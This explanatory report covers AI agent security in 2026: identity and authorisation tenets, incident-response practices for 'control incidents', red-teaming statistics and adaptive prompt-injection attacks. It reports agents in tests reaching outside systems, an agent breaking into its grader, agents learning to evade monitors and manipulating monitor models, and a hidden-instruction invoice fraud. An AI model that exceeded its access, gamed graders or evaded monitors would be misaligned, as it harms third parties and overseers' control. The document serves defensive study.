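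NIST published ten tenets on 27 October, in a blog post by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and three co-authors. They are a starting point for design. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their content:

- Every agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and someone can trace it back to whoever launched it.
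- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People get involved when the stakes rise.
- What an agent may do is decided separately from what it tries to do.
- A log that the agent can't alter records its actions.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to run demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example systems. *Shaping the future of AI security*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' commentary on the concept paper, notes that the project doesn't cover managing access for outside agents from untrusted sources. For example, a bank contacted by a customer's own agent will have to look elsewhere for advice.

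### An agent that misuses borrowed authority

Suppose a loan officer is allowed to read customer files, send email and pay invoices of up to €5,000. She asks her AI assistant to pay the invoices in her inbox. One is from a fraudster and contains a hidden instruction to send €4,000 to a new account. The fraudster has no access to the bank's payment system, so he gets the assistant to use its access for him. Security specialists call this a confused deputy attack.

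The officer may have given the assistant her own password, which NIST describes as common. If so, the payment goes through, and the log records it as hers.

With **delegation**, the assistant has its own identity and a record that it is acting for the officer. The bank can now see what happened and cut off the assistant without locking her out. But if the assistant inherits all of her rights, it can still pay the fraudster.

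**Least privilege** narrows those rights to the task. The assistant might be allowed to read the inbox and pay invoices of up to €1,000, for one hour. It doesn't need the customer files. The system would refuse the €4,000 payment but would still pay a fraudster who asked for €900.

A **separate policy decision** means another program, which the assistant can't change, approves or refuses each payment by fixed rules. It might check that the account is on a list of known suppliers' accounts and that the amount matches an order. It never reads the email, so nothing written there can change how it applies the rules. The new account isn't on the list, so the program refuses even the €900 payment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise recommends placing such controls outside the model's reasoning.

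The bank needs all of these rules together, and they still don't stop everything. A dishonest supplier with a genuine order could get paid for goods it never delivered. The rules also don't help if the assistant only writes a summary and tells the officer that an applicant is reliable because of a claim in an email.

Many agents prove their permissions with a bearer token, a string of characters that works for anyone who holds it. If the token ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the file can act as the agent. NIST points to existing methods that tie a token to a secret key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. Short expiry times also limit what a thief can do.

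### Agents that got out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, several laboratories disclosed that agents they were training or testing had reached outside systems. According to the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the agents reached Hugging Face (a site where developers share models), Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms, and 15 systems installed a malicious software package. Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on operational failures. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The article puts the real total at probably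 over 80, based on its author's own tally of laboratory reports and documented cases.

### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The National Law Review describes them in detail.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or ensuring human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act that way. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

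In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. Applied to the bank, the definitions would probably give these results:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief reads loan files with a stolen password | Yes | No |
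| A malicious email makes the assistant forward those files | Yes | No |
| The assistant finds a colleague's password and uses it to open files it may not see | Yes | Yes |
| It tries the same password, but the password has expired | Possibly | Near-miss |
| Asked only to list the invoices, it also pays them | Probably not | Yes |

The two kinds of incident need different remedies. If the malicious email caused the incident, the bank should look for the sender and similar messages. If the assistant acted without instructions, the bank should check whether other copies of the agent do the same. But the bank may not know at first which kind of incident it has, because an investigator who finds no hidden instruction may have missed one. The first response therefore has to cover both possibilities.

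### The five stages

The ten practices follow the stages of an incident:

| Stage | Practices | Examples of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Allow network access only to approved addresses; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Validation and protection of the monitors | Plant "canaries", traps that reveal an agent outside its limits |
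| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep logs and model weights; pause similar agents; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify every party whose systems the agent compromised |

In the preparation stage, the agencies tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A test environment should therefore remain closed even if one setting is wrong. Operators should watch especially closely any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before a training run or evaluation begins.

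The agencies also treat the monitors as possible targets. A monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's output, which could contain text that manipulates the monitor. Operators should attack their own monitors to find such weaknesses, and block the agent's access to the monitoring programs and logs. After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the agent's should cross-check them, presumably because a related model might share the agent's faults.

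Recovery is harder if the incident happened during training. If an agent scored better on a test by breaking into the computer that graded it, training would have made such break-ins more likely, and a developer who resumed from the latest version would keep that tendency. Punishing the model each time a monitor catches it could teach it to avoid the monitor instead. The agencies recommend procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect, although they describe the goal more than how to achieve it.

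Reporting to the government is partly mandatory because existing laws on cybersecurity incidents still apply. The agencies also ask for voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses. In the National Law Review, the law firm Epstein Becker Green expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

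### Are the victims left out?

The TechRadar article objects that the practices are written for laboratories, but none of the victims it lists was training or testing an agent at the time. Its author is the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor that would profit if potential victims bought more protection.

The document's stated audience is mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it "may also apply to deployers". CISA singles out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". The eighth practice is for laboratories to notify affected outside parties, including those that weren't the final target, but the document gives those parties no steps to take.

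The article's best evidence concerns delays. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, which would leave six days to save the earliest evidence in the Australian case. After four months, that evidence would be gone. Keeping logs for longer is sensible advice.

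Two other criticisms are weaker. The article says the definition of a control incident leaves out prompt injection, but a hijacked agent that leaks files is already a cybersecurity incident, for which companies have procedures. The article also says the monitoring practice lists the model, its supporting software, the host computer and the network, but not identities and access tokens. That practice does have this gap, but elsewhere the agencies tell operators to revoke credentials, and ExecutiveGov reports that they refer to separate guidance on protecting tokens. NIST's identity tenets followed 11 days later. If an agent enters a company's systems, the company still has to cancel its own tokens, because the laboratory can revoke only the tokens it controls.

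### Revising the general guidance on incidents

NIST also plans to change SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response, which organisations of all kinds use. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition, published in April 2025. NIST describes the plan in IR 8621, its report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants.

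According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm. Part B would give ordinary companies guidance on something like the control incident. For example, a bank that has never trained an agent could follow it if its assistant paid invoices without instructions.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports several problems that workshop participants said the revision would have to address. Responders usually contain an attack by disconnecting the affected computer, but an agent may have access to many connected services, so they also have to revoke its credentials. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an agent can behave differently each time. They therefore need detailed records of prompts, outputs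 and tool use, which may contain customers' private information. NIST has set no deadline for the revision.

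## Testing, certification and audit: what they can show

Suppose the bank is choosing between two suppliers of an email assistant. One has a certificate for how it manages AI, and the other has a report from testers who spent two weeks trying to hijack its product. Both documents are assurance, meaning evidence that something meets stated requirements, but the requirements are very different.

| What the assessor examines | Main scheme or method | Status |
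|---|---|---|
| How an organisation manages AI | ISO/IEC 42001, with ISO/IEC 42006 for the certifiers | Published in 2023 and 2025, voluntary |
| Whether a system meets EN 304 223 | ETSI TS 104 216 | In development in January 2026 |
| Whether a cloud service that uses AI meets set criteria | AIC4, a German catalogue | Published in 2021, voluntary |
| Whether attacks succeed | Red teaming and penetration tests | Common practice, with no agreed pass mark |

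### Certifying an organisation

To certify a supplier against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, an auditor reads its policies, interviews staff and checks a sample of its records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year between full audits. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, covers their auditors' knowledge of AI.

The auditor would check that the supplier had assessed the risk of prompt injection and followed its own plan for dealing with it, but wouldn't normally test the assistant by sending it a malicious email. The bank should also read the scope of the certificate, because a supplier can have one product line certified and sell the bank another.

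Audit results also depend heavily on the auditor. Huang and colleagues rated how much eight existing approaches to AI security assessment, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, depend on the assessor's judgement. They rated all eight "medium" or higher and their own method "low", although these ratings are also matters of judgement.

### Assessing a particular system

TS 104 216 is ETSI's planned document on assessing conformity with EN 304 223. ETSI was still developing it in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK. Without a common method, two assessors can run quite different tests for the same provision, such as the one requiring a system to "withstand" attacks.

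ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) are technical reports, which give assessors background guidance but don't set requirements.

The AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, covers security and robustness, data quality, explainability and bias in cloud services that use machine learning. An auditor can report either that suitable controls existed on a certain date or that they worked throughout a period, often several months. The second is much more useful to the bank, because a supplier can put controls in place for a single day. But the catalogue dates from 2021, before AI agents were common, so the bank would have to ask separately about malicious emails.

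### When has a tester broken in?

In an ordinary penetration test, the tester tries to get something they shouldn't have, such as an administrator's password or a copy of a database. With an AI system, the tester may do serious harm without getting anything of this kind.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sorts security alerts. A tester plants instructions in a document that the assistant later looks up. The assistant then downgrades a serious alert and doesn't pass it to a human analyst. The system has failed at its job, even though the tester hasn't stolen a password or entered a server.

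They propose that a tester has penetrated an AI system if four conditions hold:

- There is a feasible route for an attacker.
- The test has a defined threat model.
- The tester can observe the resulting behaviour of the AI.
- That behaviour violates an operational objective, meaning a result that the system is supposed to deliver.

These conditions exclude ordinary mistakes. Nobody has attacked the bank's loan model if it approves an honest applicant who later loses her job and defaults. The conditions probably do hold when an applicant gets a loan by inventing an income.

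The weak point of this definition is that somebody has to write the list of objectives. A competitor can copy the loan model through its public interface without making it give a wrong answer. That counts as penetration only if the bank has listed keeping the model secret as an objective. A supplier could also improve its results by listing fewer objectives.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues want test reports to include the attacker's abilities, the behaviour the attack caused, how often it succeeded, which objective it violated and how to fix the problem. The bank could ask both suppliers for these details. If a supplier reports only that its assistant "passed red teaming", the bank has almost nothing to check.

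### Why success rates are hard to compare

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), from the technology company Infosys, warns that this rate describes only one test session and may not be reproducible. Testers should therefore repeat the session and report the results together.

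They also point out that the attempts have to suit the application. Suppose testers make 100 attempts to get a banking chatbot to reveal account details, and 20 succeed. They then add 900 general attempts from a public collection, about subjects the chatbot never discusses, and all fail. The success rate falls from 20 percent to 2 percent, although the chatbot is as easy to attack as before.

Automated tests often use another model to judge whether an attack worked, and the judge makes mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The judge recognises 9 of them but also counts 2 percent of the 990 failures, or about 20, as successes. The reported success rate is 2.9 percent, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false. Someone has to read the flagged cases to identify the false ones.

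Another trap is the difference between one attempt and one target. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and an attacker makes 500 independent attempts against the same assistant. His chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3 percent

Two testers could therefore report success rates of 1 percent and 99 percent for the same assistant, and both would be right.

### What 300 failed attacks show

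If the testers make 300 attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero, because the testers may just have been unlucky. A supplier that reports a rate of zero may therefore be understating it.

Let p be the true chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

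(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the 95 percent upper bound on the true success rate is about 1 percent. At any higher rate, they would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes.

A 1 percent success rate is not very reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. A fraudster who sends the assistant 100 emails would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 0.01 percent, the testers would need about 30,000 failed attempts.

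The rule also requires independent attempts. If the testers wrote 30 different emails and sent each one ten times, and the assistant always treats identical emails the same way, they have made only 30 independent attempts, and the bound is about 10 percent.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attacks could make models reveal secrets. A filter that checked each reply before it reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.02 percent. But an automated attacker developed its later attempts from its earlier ones, so they weren't independent and the true bound is less certain.

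The bound applies only to attackers who behave like the testers, however large n is. In NIST's hijacking tests of January 2025, the attack success rate against one agent rose from 11 to 81 percent when the testers developed new attacks for it. Repeating the old attacks more times would only have made the 11 percent estimate more precise.

### When attackers adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's restrictions. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack method for each defence and kept adjusting it based on the results. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more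 than 90 percent of the time.

Two of the defences help keep a model on its user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defences. The over 500 participants in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

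Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. Many fraudsters would give up sooner, so a defence that fails this test might still be worth having, but a supplier shouldn't present it as a solution.

By the autumn of 2026, the best models had become much harder to attack with existing methods. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that attacks people had found in a public competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But when the team used groups of cooperating AI agents to search for new attacks, the new attacks still succeeded. The models' resistance fell significantly as the attacking agents became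 more capable.

Kurakin and colleagues tested 100 artificial scenarios and switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini models, so finished products may resist attacks better. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's vital signs during a conversation about tutoring. The team chose such goals to test whether a model follows a stranger's instructions at all, not whether it recognises dangerous ones. This is sensible for research, but a bank can't translate the results directly into a risk of fraud.

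The choice of test cases matters even without an adaptive attacker. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack succeeded on selected cases from existing tests, but 17.5 percent succeeded on newly generated cases when the agent had no defence. With different defences, the results on the new cases included:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Utility (how well the agent still did its tasks) |
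|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| DeBERTa | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |

A bank that looked only at the attack results would choose CaMeL, and might then find that its assistant did little useful work. The success rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests there were only 40 new cases. If so, CaMeL's 2.5 percent represents one success, and the true rate could be as high as 11 percent.

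Defences outside the model have done better against adaptive attacks. In the study of secrets, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and only the output filter withstood the attacks. Such a filter suits a secret whose exact form the operator knows, such as a password. It wouldn't stop an assistant from paying the wrong account, because it checks only replies to the user.

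*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, which restricts an agent's actions with rules that the model can't change. Standard attacks succeeded against Progent 4.2 percent of the time, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. An attacker who knew both would use the standard one, so 4.2 percent is the better estimate of the risk. The researchers tried only one adapted attack, written by hand, and call the contrast with other defences suggestive rather than conclusive.

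### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and other measures meant to keep a model from doing what its operator forbids. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev, a NIST scientist who led the work on the agency's taxonomy of attacks, published the peer-reviewed version in May 2026.

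The proof concerns a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. At first, Vassilev assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. The argument has four steps:

1. The operator's policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words.
2. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
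3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
4. The search program would be short. Apart from a fixed part, it needs only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million. For large n, a program shorter than n bits would therefore output the prompt, which contradicts the statement.

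So when n is large, the checker can't verify this statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many of them.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the proof doesn't establish this. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would output it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no attack would get past it.

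Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text at a time. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a short program may be able to output all the forbidden ones. In that case the statement is false, and a checker that doesn't accept it is working correctly. The second version is therefore weaker than the first.

The conclusion may well be right anyway, but the experiments with adaptive attackers are better evidence for it. The proof also doesn't show how to find a successful prompt, how many there are or how much effort finding one would take.

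Vassilev recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks too expensive. If a fraudster spends €5,000 to find a working prompt, and the bank's payment limits let him take only €900 before someone stops him, he loses money. But if the same prompt works at ten such banks, he makes a €4,000 profit, so the banks would benefit from warning one another quickly.

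A one-time approval fits badly with this advice, because the assessor can try only the attacks known at the time and the supplier may later change the model. ETSI (2026) made a similar argument when it released TS 104 008, a voluntary specification for automated, continuous conformity assessment. The specification is designed to support the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires after a product reaches the market. Software can check every day that logging is on and that the model file hasn't changed. Finding new attacks is harder to automate, and an AI system that is tested only against last year's attacks will keep passing even after attackers switch to new ones.

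### Audits under laws and voluntary commitments

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also covers audits, but it is voluntary.

How much these audits can show about security depends on what the auditor does. Reading a company's records can reveal that it never tested an update, or that it ignored a failed test. To learn whether the tests were any good, the auditor has to repeat some of them and try attacks the company didn't choose. Registration alone doesn't mean an auditor can do this.

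A company that updates its model every month will release about 12 versions between annual audits. The auditor can't attack versions that don't exist yet, but can check that the company has to test each update and can't release one that fails. The auditor can also choose a few past updates at random and ask for evidence that they were tested.

An auditor's independence is also hard to judge from outside, since companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports too many problems may not be rehired. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors or limiting how many years in a row one firm may audit the same company.

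### Does following a standard make attacks less likely?

The experiments above compare models and defences, not organisations, so they can't show whether a firm that follows ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 304 223 suffers fewer successful attacks than one that doesn't.

Counting reported incidents could give the wrong answer about whether certification reduces successful attacks. Suppose 100 certified firms suffer 10 successful attacks in a year and notice and report 8 of them, because the standard has led them to keep good logs. Another 100 firms without certificates suffer 20 but notice and report only 4. The certified firms would report twice as many attacks even though they suffered half as many.

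The firms also differ in other ways. Those that pay for certification probably have larger security budgets, which would make the standard look more effective than it is. Others may adopt a standard because they have already suffered an attack, which would make it look less effective than it is.

A better study would have the same testers attack systems from firms with and without certificates, spending the same amount of time on each and not knowing which firms were certified. They would test each certified firm before it adopted the standard and a year later, then compare the change in its results with the change at firms that hadn't adopted it. The testers would also have to develop new attacks for each system, because otherwise a firm could do well just by blocking the published ones.
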